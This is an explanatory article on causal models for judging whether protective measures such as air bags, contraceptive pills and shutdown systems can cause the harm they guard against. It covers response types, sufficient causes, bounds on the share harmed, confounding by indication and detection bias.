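# How protective measures can increase the probability of harm: causal models for judging safety features

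## How a safety measure can add to the harm it is meant to prevent

In a frontal crash, a front-seat air bag inflates in a fraction of a second and keeps an adult's head and chest from hitting the dashboard. But the bag hits a small child who sits close to it while it is still expanding, and the blow can kill. Some of the children killed this way would have survived the crash without the air bag.

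A protective measure is anything that people add to a system, or give to a person, in order to lower the probability of a stated harm. Engineers call it a safety feature when it is part of a machine or a program. Vaccines, air bags, emergency shutdown systems and filters on software all qualify. Any of them can also bring about the harm it was built against, and two causal models, one from statistics and one from philosophy and epidemiology, make it possible to say exactly how. Before the models, though, it helps to know what somebody means who says that a safety measure is dangerous, because the sentence can carry three different claims:

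- The population claim: the measure raises the risk of the harm, taken over everyone who receives it.
- The group claim: the measure raises the risk in a group that somebody can pick out beforehand, such as small children in front seats, whatever it does for everyone else.
- The individual claim: some people come to harm because of the measure, although the average risk falls, and perhaps nobody can tell in advance who they are.

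The air bag case supports the group and individual claims, but not the population claim. People who cite children's deaths as a reason to abolish air bags are treating evidence for the first two claims as evidence for the third. The claims also call for different remedies. If the population claim is true, that is a reason to withdraw the measure, whereas the group claim is a reason to move the child to the back seat. If only the individual claim is true, there may be nobody to exempt.

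### What would have happened otherwise

Potential outcomes are what would happen to one unit (a person, a plant, one run of a program) with the measure and without it. The measure affects that unit if the two outcomes differ. Only one of them can happen, since nobody can have the same crash both with and without an air bag. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference (Suzuki, 2025, *Unraveling Causality*).

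Two potential outcomes, each either harm or no harm, make four possible pairs, called response types. Epidemiologists usually label them "causal", "preventive", "doomed" and "immune", but for a protective measure, "harmed" and "saved" are clearer names for the first two. The table uses invented numbers to sort 100 front-seat passengers, all in a serious frontal crash, by type.

| Response type | With the air bag | Without it | 90 adults | 10 small children | All 100 |
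|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | dies | survives | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Saved | survives | dies | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Doomed | dies | dies | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Immune | survives | survives | 75 | 6 | 81 |
| Deaths if all have air bags | | | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Deaths if none has | | | 14 | 2 | 16 |

In this example, air bags reduce deaths from 16 to 8. The average effect is the risk with the measure minus the risk without it in the same population. Here it is minus 8 percentage points, so the population claim is false. The group claim is true, because deaths among children rise from 2 to 3. The individual claim is true even among adults, because the air bag kills one adult who would have lived without it, although it greatly reduces adult deaths overall.

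Nobody could identify that adult, because he and the four doomed adults all die in cars with air bags and are counted together. The death counts can't even show whether anyone was harmed. If 9 adults were saved, 5 doomed, 76 immune and none harmed, there would still be 5 deaths with air bags and 14 without. A good experiment can therefore settle the population claim and the group claim, but death counts alone will often leave the individual claim open.

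The effect of a safety measure depends on the mix of people as much as on the device, so a statement about the effect is incomplete unless it names the population. In the table, an air bag lowers an adult's risk by ten percentage points and raises a child's by ten. In a population with more children than adults, the same bag would raise the total risk, and the population claim would be true. Suzuki makes the same point with an imaginary study of a harmful exposure, which raises risk by 5 percentage points among the people who had it and would have raised it by 15 among those who did not. The average increase across both groups is 9 points.

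Researchers often rule out one response type by assuming monotonicity, which for a protective measure means that it never causes the harm in anyone. In *Sufficient component cause simulations*, Kezios and Hayes-Larson (2023) simulated the effect of low education on dementia and assumed that low education never prevents dementia. Across 1,000 samples of 10,000 people, low education made the difference in 5.4% of people, exactly the difference in risk between the two groups. The two figures match because the effects go in only one direction. In the table, effects go in both directions, so the 8-point fall in risk is the net result of the air bag saving 11 people and killing 3. Monotonicity may be a fair assumption for some measures, but it can't help establish whether a measure harms people, because it assumes that the measure doesn't.

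Some philosophers concluded that such averages have little value. Ellery Eells called the average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept" because it changes with the makeup of the population. Weinberger, in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, thinks this objection confuses two problems: whether an estimate is biased and how much people differ. An estimate can be unbiased even if nobody knows whether the effect has the same direction in every person. Weinberger's example is military combat, which raises the risk of post-traumatic stress disorder but could conceivably lower it for a few soldiers by preparing them for later stress. The average effect still correctly describes the soldiers as a population, but it is a poor guide to how combat affects any one of them.

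### What has to come together for the harm to happen

In the table, two children die because of the air bag, but the table doesn't show how the bag kills them or why six others are unhurt. The sufficient-cause model is used to explain both.

A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together make the harm happen. Each condition is a component cause, and "minimal" means that if any one is removed, the set no longer produces the harm. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* uses an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, in which contaminated water causes cholera only when other factors are also present.

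Epidemiologists draw each sufficient cause as a circle cut into slices, one slice per component. The diagram in Kezios and Hayes-Larson has three circles, and it fits the air bag well:

- The air-bag circle contains the air bag, a crash hard enough to fire it, and a small body close to the dashboard.
- The no-air-bag circle contains the absence of an air bag, a frontal crash, and an adult whom nothing else will stop in time.
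- The either-way circle has no slice for the air bag at all. A lorry crushes the cabin, say.

The passenger dies when all the slices of any one circle are present. The conditions that complete a circle with the measure are called its partner conditions. Each circle also needs a slice for unidentified conditions, which in the model explain why one child dies and another in a similar seat doesn't.

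An absence can count as a cause under Rothman's 1976 definition, which *Educational note* quotes. Rothman defines a cause as an act, event or state of nature that "initiates or permits" a sequence of events ending in the effect. A missing air bag fits this definition because it permits the head to reach the dashboard, even though it initiates nothing.

When a safety measure is part of one set of conditions that causes harm and its absence is part of another, removing the measure blocks the first set but contributes to the second. Removing a car's air bag prevents it from harming a child, but also contributes to harm that an air bag could prevent. Moving the child to the back seat prevents the air bag from harming the child just as reliably, and keeps the air bag for the adults who need it. The sufficient-cause model helps identify options like this one that we would miss if we compared only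 "air bag" with "no air bag".

The circles also show why the size of an effect depends on how common the other component causes are in the population, a point Kezios and Hayes-Larson stress. The ten children in the table do badly because the air bag's partner conditions are common among them, and nothing else about children makes air bags bad for them.

### One pill, two routes to a blood clot

The standard example of a cause that can both produce and prevent the same effect is the contraceptive pill. The philosopher Germund Hesslow used it in 1976 as a counterexample to Patrick Suppes's theory of causation, which held that a cause raises the probability of its effect. The pill can cause thrombosis, a blood clot in a vessel, but it also prevents pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. In the terms used above, the pill is a component of one sufficient cause of a clot, and the absence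 of the pill is a component of another, together with fertility, a male partner and whatever makes a pregnant woman develop a clot.

In *Should Causal Models always be Markovian?*, Gillies and Sudbury (2012) consider the contraceptive pill and thrombosis in young women who have male partners and no other contraceptive available. Suppose that pregnancy carries a higher risk of thrombosis than the pill does. A woman in this population who stops taking the pill will very probably become pregnant, so her risk of a clot may well go up. Among women who do not become pregnant, pill users have more clots than non-users. Among those who do, women who were taking the pill (which sometimes fails) are again likely to be at higher risk than women who were not. The pill causes clots and looks harmful within each group, but women who take it have fewer clots overall because it makes them less likely to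 become pregnant.

Modern figures for clots in the veins bear out the supposition, more or less. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine collected them for a guideline, ASRM's *Combined hormonal contraception and the risk of venous thromboembolism* (2016):

| | Clots per 10,000 woman-years |
|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor postpartum | 1–5 |
| Users of combined hormonal contraceptives | 3–15 |
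| Pregnancy | 5–20 |
| Postpartum | 40–65 |

The ranges for contraceptive users and for pregnancy overlap a good deal, and pregnancy is clearly worse only when the period after birth is included.

A rough calculation, using the middle of each range and counting three months as postpartum, gives between 22 and 23 clots per 10,000 women for a year spent pregnant and then postpartum, 9 for a year on the pill, and 3 for a year with neither. On those numbers, the pill prevents more clots than it causes if more than about three in ten of the women taking it would otherwise spend the year pregnant and then postpartum. HealthDay's *Venous Thromboembolism Risk Higher for Certain Hormonal Contraceptives* (2025) reports a Danish study of nearly 1.4 million women and girls that found rates of 10.0 on combined pills and 2.0 with no hormonal contraception, which raises the threshold to about four in ten.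 A British notice to prescribers, *Combined hormonal contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* (2014), puts the rate for pills containing the hormone levonorgestrel at only 5 to 7, which lowers the threshold to about one in five.

Young couples who use no contraception conceive often enough to exceed any of these thresholds. But a woman whose alternative is a copper coil has almost no chance of pregnancy either way, so for her the pill only adds to the risk of clots. Whether the pill protects a woman against thrombosis depends on what she would do without it, so Hesslow's example relies mainly on his stipulation that no other contraceptive is available.

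In the table of passengers, much of the air bag's benefit and harm fall on different people, so a rule about seating can separate the two. The pill's harmful and protective routes, however, can both operate in the same woman. In *Path-Specific Effects*, Weinberger traces the difficulties philosophers met when they tried to treat her as a mixture of two populations, one for each route. He proposes defining the effect by each route separately, roughly as the change in thrombosis that would follow if the pill's influence travelled by that route alone, and distinguishing both from the net effect. For managing such a measure, sorting people into groups may therefore not help much, but changing the measure might. The British notice lists levonorgestrel among the hormones with the lowest risk of clots, so a prescriber who chooses it can reduce the harmful effect while keeping the protective one.

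### Where the models come from and what each is for

Suzuki finds the idea behind potential outcomes in David Hume, who wrote in the eighteenth century that without the cause the effect would never have existed. Jerzy Neyman gave the idea a mathematical form in 1923, in a paper on agricultural field trials that assigned to every plot the yield it would give under each variety of crop. Donald Rubin extended the approach in 1974 to studies without random assignment. The sufficient-cause model developed separately. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1965 that what people call a cause is usually one part of a larger set of conditions. The part cannot produce the result alone, but it is necessary to the set, and the whole set is enough to produce the result, although other sets could also do so. The air bag fits this description because it kills nobody by itself but is a necessary part of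 a combination that is enough to kill a child, and children also die in crashes in other ways. Rothman introduced a model with the same structure to epidemiology in 1976.

Suzuki distinguishes the two models by the questions they help answer. Potential outcomes are used to answer "what if?", such as what would happen to a group of people if they all had the safety measure, or if none did. Sufficient causes are used to answer "why does it happen?" or, after an accident, "why did it happen?" A regulator deciding whether to require air bags needs an answer to "what if?", while an engineer redesigning an air bag after a death needs to know which conditions combined to cause it.

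The questions are harder to keep apart once a particular person has died. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2016), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, observe that statisticians usually study the effects of causes, while courts want to know the causes of effects, and that a court can hardly avoid asking what would have happened otherwise. The answers tend to rest on assumptions that nobody can test. Suppose the family of one of the five adults who died with an air bag sues the manufacturer. The chance that the air bag killed that person is one in five using the numbers in the table, but zero for the other set of adults, which has the same death counts and no one of the harmed type.

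## Stating the comparison and estimating the effect

Anyone who claims that air bags raise the risk of death must specify five things before others can check the claim. Changing any one of them can change the answer.

- The measure: an air bag that always inflates at full force, or one that a weight sensor switches off when a child is in the seat?
- The alternative: no air bag, or a different air bag? As with the contraceptive pill, the answer can depend on what people would use instead.
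- The harm: death, or any injury? A bag that saves a driver's life may break his wrist.
- The time window: death at the roadside, within 30 days, or within a year?
- The population: everyone who rides in a front seat, or only the people whose cars already have the bag?

Whether a measure counts as harmful can depend on the time window, which is easy to overlook. Suppose an air bag kills a passenger at once, in a car that then catches fire and would have killed him ten minutes later. He is of the harmed type in a study of deaths within five minutes, but in a study of deaths within an hour he is doomed, and the air bag has no effect on him. Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012), in *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, call this giving "priority to the doomed". A comparison at the end of the window misses any harm that the measure only brought forward. If the window is long enough,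 everyone dies within it, so no measure has any effect on whether they die.

The choice of population matters because people who have a protective measure often differ from those who don't. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, list separate effects for everyone, for those with the exposure and for those without it, and warn that these effects can differ substantially. They recommend describing a "target trial", the imaginary randomised experiment that would answer the question. Describing it may show that two people who disagree about air bags have different trials in mind.

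### One outcome with the measure and one without

The comparison also assumes that each unit has exactly one outcome with the measure and one without it. Donald Rubin named this the stable unit treatment value assumption. It fails if the measure comes in versions that have different effects, or if one unit's outcome depends on whether other units have the measure.

Schwartz and colleagues illustrate the problem of versions with an imaginary trial of cycling for weight loss. The researchers tell people to ride 30 miles a week on a local path, without noticing that part of it is hilly and part is flat. Some people would lose weight only on the hills and others only on the flat, so "cycling" has no single outcome for them. If most rides in the trial were on hills, a later programme that sends everyone along the flat won't reproduce the trial's result.

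If a measure is vaguely defined, it can look protective in one study and harmful in another. Suppose that 5% of plants without an emergency shutdown system have a serious accident within ten years, compared with 2% of plants with a gradual shutdown and 8% of plants with an abrupt one. If three quarters of the systems in a study are gradual, the average risk for plants with a system is 3.5%, and shutdown systems look protective. If three quarters are abrupt, the average is 6.5%, and they look harmful. Both averages are correct, but a plant owner deciding what to install needs the separate risks for gradual and abrupt shutdown.

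Comparing protected and unprotected units can also mislead when protecting one unit changes the risk to another. Suppose a street of 100 houses has ten burglaries a year. Half the households fit alarms, and burglars respond by going next door, so the next year there are two burglaries in houses with alarms and eight in the others. Alarms appear to cut the risk from 16% to 4%, although the street still has ten burglaries. Vaccines can produce the opposite error because they also protect unvaccinated neighbours, so comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people understates the benefit.

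The remedy Schwartz and colleagues describe is to include the hidden differences in the comparison. Gradual and abrupt shutdown become two measures, and a house with the only alarm in the street becomes a different case from a house whose neighbours also have alarms. For burglaries, comparing whole streets would also work. But a very narrow definition, though it avoids ambiguity, gives a result that applies to little else. Schwartz and colleagues think every study has some variation between versions. In their view, this doesn't make the result false for the study that produced it, but it makes expecting the same result elsewhere risky.

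### The average effect is the share harmed minus the share saved

Once the comparison is clear, the four response types give a simple formula for the average effect. Only harmed and doomed units come to harm with the measure, and only saved and doomed units come to harm without it:

risk with the measure = share harmed + share doomed

risk without the measure = share saved + share doomed

The doomed appear in both lines, so they cancel when we subtract:

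average effect = share harmed − share saved

For the 100 passengers in the earlier table, that is 3 minus 11, a fall of 8 percentage points. The formula also shows that we can infer little about individuals from an average effect of zero. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website where half the users click under the old design and half click under the new one. The change might affect nobody, or it might make half the users click who otherwise wouldn't and stop the other half from clicking. If each user's two outcomes were independent, like two coin tosses, the new design would lose the clicks of a quarter of the users and gain those of another quarter.

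### How large the share harmed could be

Researchers have several names for the share harmed. *Beyond Conditional Average Effects* (2026) lists "treatment harm rate" and "fraction negatively affected". The risks with and without the measure set limits on this share but are not enough to calculate it.

Harmed units come to harm with the measure, so their share can't exceed the risk with the measure. They would be safe without it, so their share can't exceed the share of units that would be safe without it, which is 1 minus the risk without. And because the share saved can't be negative, the share harmed must be at least as large as any rise in risk. Together:

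max(0, risk with − risk without) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(risk with, 1 − risk without)

Tian and Pearl (2013) derive these limits in *Probabilities of Causation* and show that they are sharp, meaning that no analysis can narrow them without more data or assumptions.

If a measure lowers a risk from 10% to 6%, the share of people it harms could be as low as zero, because the risk fell, or as high as 6%. The table shows three populations of 100 people that would each produce these results.

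| Response type | Nobody harmed | Some harmed | As many harmed as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Saved | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Doomed | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Immune | 90 | 87 | 84 |
| Harm if all have the measure | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Harm if none has it | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Even a perfect trial with a million participants could not distinguish between these populations. It would show that the measure saves more people than it harms, by 4 in every 100, but not that it harms nobody.

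It would be just as wrong to report that the measure harms 6% of people. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (2026) points out that an upper limit of this kind is the worst value that fits the data and gives no evidence that so much harm occurs. The share harmed could reach 6% only if nobody were doomed, so the measure would have to prevent every harm that would have happened without it and cause every harm that happens with it. That is hard to believe of most measures, since some crashes, for instance, kill the passenger with or without an air bag. If investigators established that four of six deaths would have happened anyway, the upper limit would drop from 6% to 2%.

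The upper limit on the share of people a measure harms is also low whenever little risk remains with the measure in place. If one person in 10,000 comes to harm with the measure, the measure can't be harming more than one in 10,000, however many it saves.

When harm is common, the other upper limit can be the smaller one. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) discusses a trial in which 49% of patients recovered with treatment and 21% without it. The treatment could have prevented the recovery of at most 21% of patients, since nobody else would have recovered without it.

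### Narrowing the range

More information about the people in a study can narrow the limits. Kallus calculates them separately for each group with the same recorded characteristics, then averages them, weighted by group size. In the air bag table, deaths among all 100 passengers fall from 16 to 8, so the share harmed could be anything from zero to 8%. But deaths among the ten children rise from 2 to 3, so the air bag must have killed at least one child. Separating the children raises the lower limit from zero to 1%, although the true figure of 3% still cannot be determined.

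Kallus applied the method to a French trial of three programmes for unemployed people: standard benefits, publicly run counselling and privately run counselling. Switching from private to public counselling would slightly raise the average chance of finding a job within six months, so a government might well make the switch. Without background information on the participants, the data are consistent with the switch harming nobody. Adding that information raises the lower limit on the share harmed above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people would stay unemployed who would have found work under the private programme. The result doesn't identify them, but Kallus suggests looking first at groups for which the average effect is negative.

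People's own choices can also serve as a recorded characteristic. Watson and Beckers supplement their trial with invented data on patients who are free to decide, 70% of whom choose the treatment. Combining the two sources gives the outcomes with and without treatment, both for patients who would choose it and for those who would decline it. At most 10% of the choosers and 30% of the decliners could be harmed, which lowers the upper limit on the share of all patients harmed from 21% to 16%.

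### What monotonicity would add

Assuming monotonicity (no units of the harmed type) would remove the uncertainty. In the example with risks of 10% and 6%, only the first column of the table would remain, with 4% saved, 6% doomed and 90% immune.

Vaccine researchers often assume that a vaccine never causes the infection it is meant to prevent. Codi, Rogawski McQuade and colleagues (2026) do so in *Causal Vaccine Effects on Post-infection Outcomes in the Naturally Infected*. Under this assumption, everyone who catches the infection despite the vaccine would have caught it anyway, so the infection rates with and without the vaccine give the size of every type. Codi and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for vaccines that have reached large trials, but they note that it could fail if vaccinated people take more risks. Blinding makes this less likely, because participants don't know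 whether they received the vaccine. Outside a trial people usually do know, so the assumption may fail once the vaccine is in general use, even if it was reasonable in the trial.

Assuming monotonicity means assuming that a measure harms no one, which is what we are trying to find out. We can still treat it as a hypothesis. Data can refute it by showing a reliable rise in risk in any group, as with the children in the air bag table, but can't confirm it, even if risk falls in every group.

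A further difficulty arises if outcomes depend partly on chance. If a person has a 40% chance of an accident without a measure and a 30% chance with it, and the two outcomes are independent, he has an 18% chance (30% of 60%) of having an accident with the measure that he would have escaped without it. In that case he counts as harmed, even though the measure lowered his risk. To rule this out for everyone, monotonicity would require that each person either can't come to harm with the measure or is certain to come to harm without it. Watson and Beckers consider this too demanding for truly random outcomes. Their objection may also apply to repeated runs of an AI agent.

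They propose a weaker assumption, that the measure never raises anyone's probability of harm. In their medical example, this lowers the upper limit on the share harmed from 16% to 11.5%, but not to zero. Whether the measure "harmed" someone who had better odds and then bad luck depends partly on how harm is defined. Changing the definition wouldn't make the ordinary limits wrong, because Watson and Beckers prove that these limits are the same whether or not outcomes are random.

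### Was the measure necessary for this harm?

After an accident, people ask a narrower question. A family suing over the death of an adult in a car with an air bag wants to know whether he would have lived without the air bag. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the probability of necessity to express this kind of question. For a protective measure, it is the probability that a unit that had the measure and was harmed would not have been harmed without it.

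Units that come to harm with the measure are either harmed or doomed. If the measure was assigned at random, or as if at random, then:

probability of necessity = share harmed ÷ risk with the measure

The limits on the share harmed therefore also limit this probability. Suppose the risk is 12% without a measure and 30% with it. Of every 100 units, 30 come to harm with the measure, and at least 18 must be of the harmed type. So at least 18 in 30, or 60%, of the harms under the measure would not have happened without it. The figure could be as high as 100%, if the measure causes all 30 harms and prevents the 12 that would have happened without it.

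It would be exactly 60% if the measure never saved anyone. Tian and Pearl call this assumption "monotonicity" because they have harmful exposures in mind, whereas here the word has the opposite meaning. The assumption may be reasonable for asbestos, but it would be strange to make it about a measure designed to protect people.

Epidemiologists often write the lower limit as 1 − 1/RR, where RR, the relative risk, is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. In the example, RR is 2.5. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding a defendant responsible. If the comparison is fair, a relative risk above 2 means the exposure was more likely than not to have been necessary for the harm. But a relative risk below 2 doesn't show the opposite, because the formula gives only a lower limit. For the adults, the risk of death is lower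 with air bags, and the probability of necessity could be anything from 0 to 100%. Neither the average benefit to adults nor the death counts alone can therefore settle the argument between the manufacturer and the family.

Additional data can sometimes settle such a case. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over Mr A, who died after choosing to take a painkiller. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 died without it, so the lower limit is only 2 in 16, or 12.5%. Outside the trial, where patients chose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users.

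Based on the trial, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 deaths among patients who declined it account for all of those, so none of the 1,000 users would have died without it. The two users who did die, including Mr A, must therefore have died because of the drug. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers. The argument also assumes that the trial patients and these 2,000 patients come from the same population, and it ignores sampling error.

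### Measures go where the danger is greatest

In the example, among patients who chose for themselves, painkiller users died far less often than non-users because terminally ill patients avoided the drug. Anyone who saw only these patients would think the drug saved lives. Protective measures, by contrast, often go where the risk is highest. Engineers put barriers on the most dangerous bends, and doctors give preventive drugs to the patients they worry about most, so the measures and the harm tend to appear together.

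Suppose there are 100 high-risk sites and 100 low-risk sites. The measure halves the risk at every site, from 20% to 10% at high-risk sites and from 2% to 1% at low-risk ones. Managers have installed it at 80 of the high-risk sites and 20 of the low-risk ones.

| | Sites with the measure | Risk | Expected accidents | Sites without it | Risk | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 80 | 10% | 8.0 | 20 | 20% | 4.0 |
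| Low-risk | 20 | 1% | 0.2 | 80 | 2% | 1.6 |
| All | 100 | 8.2% | 8.2 | 100 | 5.6% | 5.6 |

Installing the measure everywhere would give a risk of 5.5%, and removing it everywhere would give 11%. In the crude comparison, however, the risk is 8.2% with the measure and 5.6% without it, so the measure appears to raise the risk by nearly half. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for using a treatment (its "indication") is also a reason to expect a bad outcome.

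The response types show where the comparison goes wrong. *A counterfactual approach to bias and effect modification* (Suzuki, Mitsuhashi and colleagues, 2013) uses them to separate an association from an effect. The formula for the average effect works because the same share of doomed units appears in both risks and cancels out. Here the shares differ, so they don't cancel. If the measure harms no site, 8.2 of the 100 sites with the measure are doomed, but only 2.8 of the 100 sites without it. The crude comparison counts the 5.4 extra doomed sites against the measure.

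The obvious correction is to compare high-risk sites with high-risk sites and low-risk with low-risk. In both comparisons, the measure halves the risk, and averaging over all 200 sites gives the correct fall of 5.5 points. The effect is 8.2 points among the sites that already have the measure, because most of them are high-risk, and 2.8 points among those that lack it. A manager considering removing the measure needs the 8.2 figure, while one considering extending it needs the 2.8.

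This correction works only if someone recorded which sites were high-risk. If managers relied on unrecorded hunches, or if the records group sites too broadly, some of the bias will remain. Each risk group must also include some sites with the measure and some without it. If managers had installed it at all 100 high-risk sites, there would be no high-risk sites without it for comparison. Igelström and colleagues list this requirement, which they call positivity, among the assumptions needed to estimate an effect.

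*Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) gives the limits on the average effect when we assume nothing about how managers chose the sites. The limits come from filling in the missing outcomes in the most favourable way and then in the least favourable. For the 200 sites, the average effect could be anything from a fall of 48.7 points to a rise of 51.3. The limits always include zero, so the records alone can't show whether the measure raises or lowers the risk.

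### Better detection can look like more harm

Measures that help people notice harm can appear to cause it. A carbon monoxide alarm alerts a family who might otherwise have blamed their headaches on a cold. Households with alarms may therefore report more leaks, even if the alarms reduce poisonings.

If the measure that lowers a risk from 10% to 6% includes monitoring equipment, staff might notice 90% of incidents with it but only half without it. They would then record incidents at 5.4% of sites with the measure and 5% of sites without it. The recorded rate would be higher with the measure, even though the measure prevents four incidents in ten. The recorded rate rises whenever a measure improves detection by a larger factor than it reduces the risk. Here the factors are 1.8 for detection and about 1.7 for risk.

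Epidemiologists call this detection bias. It is an example of what Igelström and colleagues call differential measurement error, in which the size of the error depends on another variable, here whether a site has the protective measure. Adjusting for the danger of each site won't remove the bias, because it would arise even if all the sites were identical. To avoid it, researchers can look equally hard for harm in both groups, for example by having inspectors who don't know which sites have the measure check a sample of each. Or they can count only harms that nobody could miss, such as deaths. If recorded incidents rise after a measure is introduced but deaths fall, better detection is a likely explanation.

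### What randomisation settles

In a randomised trial, chance determines which units get the measure. On average, the two groups then contain the same proportions of harmed, saved, doomed and immune units, so the doomed units cancel out and the difference in risk is the average effect. Suzuki and colleagues stress how this differs from statistical adjustment. Randomisation prevents a link between danger and the measure from forming, even for dangers nobody has thought of. With adjustment, the link remains and researchers try to remove its influence afterwards, which they can do only for recorded dangers.

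A large enough trial can therefore settle the population claim, and the group claim for any sizeable group that the researchers recorded beforehand. It leaves the individual claim open. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that a trial shows how outcomes are distributed with and without the measure, but not which two outcomes belong to the same person. Some statisticians don't think this matters much. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) argue against counting individual harms at all when choosing between treatments, because doing so can rank treatment A above B, B above C, and C above A.

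Randomisation doesn't fix every problem with a comparison either. If the monitoring equipment in the last example had gone to randomly chosen sites, the records would still have shown 5.4% against 5%. If alarms send burglars next door, a trial of individual houses will be as misleading as an ordinary survey. People also don't always use what a trial offers them. In JOBS II, a trial of a job-search programme for unemployed workers in Michigan that Watson and Beckers analyse, only 54% of those offered the programme attended. Comparing everyone who was offered it with everyone who wasn't keeps the benefit of randomisation, but measures the effect of the offer. Comparing those who attended with everyone else would measure something closer to the effect of the programme itself, but people's own choices would again influence the result.

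The result also applies only to people like those in the trial. If researchers had tested air bags on the 90 adults in the earlier table, they would have found that deaths fell from 14 to 5 and learned nothing about children. A larger trial of adults would have given a more precise answer for adults, but still no information about children. Researchers have to suspect that air bags might endanger children before they can discover that danger.

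## Listing the routes to harm that include the measure

The sufficient-cause model gives people looking for unsuspected dangers a form to fill in. The three kinds of route in the air bag's circles can exist for any protective measure:

harm occurs if (A and the measure) or (B and no measure) or C

A is the partner condition, B is the danger that the measure removes, and C is everything that causes harm with or without the measure. For the air bag, A is a small body close to the dashboard in a hard crash, B is an adult whom nothing else will stop, and C is a lorry that crushes the cabin. Schwartz and colleagues describe the same three routes for any exposure that causes a disease in some circumstances and prevents it in others. Each letter can cover several combinations of conditions, so A includes both a toddler and a short driver who sits against the steering wheel.

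### From three conditions to four response types

A, B and C can each hold or not, which makes eight kinds of person, which Suzuki calls risk status types. A person comes to harm with the measure if A or C holds, and without it if B or C holds. These two conditions determine which of the four response types each of the eight belongs to.

| A | B | C | With the measure | Without it | Response type |
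|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Harm, through A | No harm | Harmed |
| No | Yes | No | No harm | Harm, through B | Saved |
| No | No | No | No harm | No harm | Immune |
| Yes | Yes | No | Harm, through A | Harm, through B | Doomed |
| Either | Either | Yes | Harm | Harm | Doomed |

The last row covers four of the eight kinds of person and the fourth row covers one, so five of the eight are doomed. An example from the fourth row is an unbelted child sitting close to the dashboard. The air bag kills him if the car has one, and the dashboard kills him if it doesn't. Death counts group him with the passenger in the crushed cabin, although moving him to the back seat would have saved him from both the bag and the dashboard.

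A partial remedy can increase the bag's net harm without any change to the bag, simply by making something else in the car safer. Suppose his parents fasten a belt that would keep him off the dashboard but still leaves him within reach of the bag. B no longer holds but A still does, so he has changed from doomed to harmed, and the bag now kills a child who would have lived without it.

This row also shows that the monotonicity assumption is ambiguous. If everyone with A also has B or C, no one is of the harmed type, so the potential outcomes satisfy the assumption even though air bags are killing children. Kezios and Hayes-Larson distinguish a strong version of the assumption, under which the route doesn't exist, from a weaker one, under which nobody in the sample would complete only that route. Suzuki and colleagues also warn readers not to confuse the two. An engineer who wants to show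 that a design is harmless needs to establish the strong version, and response types aren't enough to do that.

### The measure raises risk when A is more common than B

Let a, b and c be the shares of people for whom A, B and C hold, and assume that A and B are each independent of C. A person with the measure escapes only if he has neither A nor C. Because the two are independent, the chances of escaping each one multiply, as they do for the separate mechanisms in *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026). His chance of escaping is (1−a)(1−c), and his risk is whatever remains:

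risk with the measure = 1 − (1−a)(1−c) = c + (1−c)a

risk without the measure = 1 − (1−b)(1−c) = c + (1−c)b

average effect = (1−c)(a−b)

Unless C harms everyone, the measure raises the risk exactly when a is greater than b. The other causes of harm shrink the measure's effect, whether harmful or protective, but can't reverse it. Kezios and Hayes-Larson's dementia simulation is a special case with b = 0. They gave 6% of people the partner condition for low education and 10% some other sufficient cause, so the effect was 0.90 × 0.06, or 5.4 percentage points.

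For example, a measure might protect against a danger that threatens 10% of people (b = 0.10), where 1% come to harm regardless (c = 0.01). If the partner condition holds for 2% of people, the risk is 2.98% with the measure and 10.9% without it. If the condition holds for 30%, the risk with the measure is 30.7%, nearly three times the risk without it. The table sorts 10,000 people by type in both cases, assuming that A and B are also independent of each other.

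| | a = 0.02 | a = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 178 | 2,673 |
| Saved | 970 | 693 |
| Doomed | 120 | 397 |
| Immune | 8,732 | 6,237 |
| Harm if all have the measure | 298 | 3,070 |
| Harm if none has it | 1,090 | 1,090 |

The average effect doesn't depend on that last assumption, but the number of people of each type does. If everyone with A also had B in the first case, the two risks would still be 2.98% and 10.9%, but nobody would be of the harmed type.

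A fall in b can reverse the effect as easily as a rise in a. Suppose that better brakes reduce the share of people affected by the danger from 10% to 1%, while A stays at 2%. The risk is then 1.99% without the measure and 2.98% with it, so a measure that used to prevent most of the harm now causes more than it prevents. A regulator who looks only for changes in the measure would miss this reversal.

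The assumption of independence from C often fails. A hard crash is part of both the air-bag circle and the crushed-cabin circle, so people with A are more likely than others to have C. In the extreme case where all of the 1% with C also have A, the risk with the measure is 2% instead of 2.98%, because half of the people with A already have C. The rule then becomes that the measure raises risk when A is more common than B among people who don't have C.

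Some routes lead to harm only some of the time, even when every known condition is present. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) describes how VanderWeele and Robins extended the model to cover such routes by giving each sufficient cause a random term for whether it is sufficient on a given occasion. In the formula, *a* is then the share of occasions on which the route would lead to harm. If one front-seat passenger in ten is small and close to the airbag, and the airbag would kill one in five of those passengers, *a* is 2%.

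### How often the measure appears in accident files

An investigator usually sees files only on the people who came to harm, and these can make a good measure look harmful. In the first column of the table, 298 people come to harm with the measure. A holds for 200 of them, so the route that includes the measure was complete in about two thirds of the files. But the measure prevents 970 harms and adds 178, and the investigator has no files on the people it saved.

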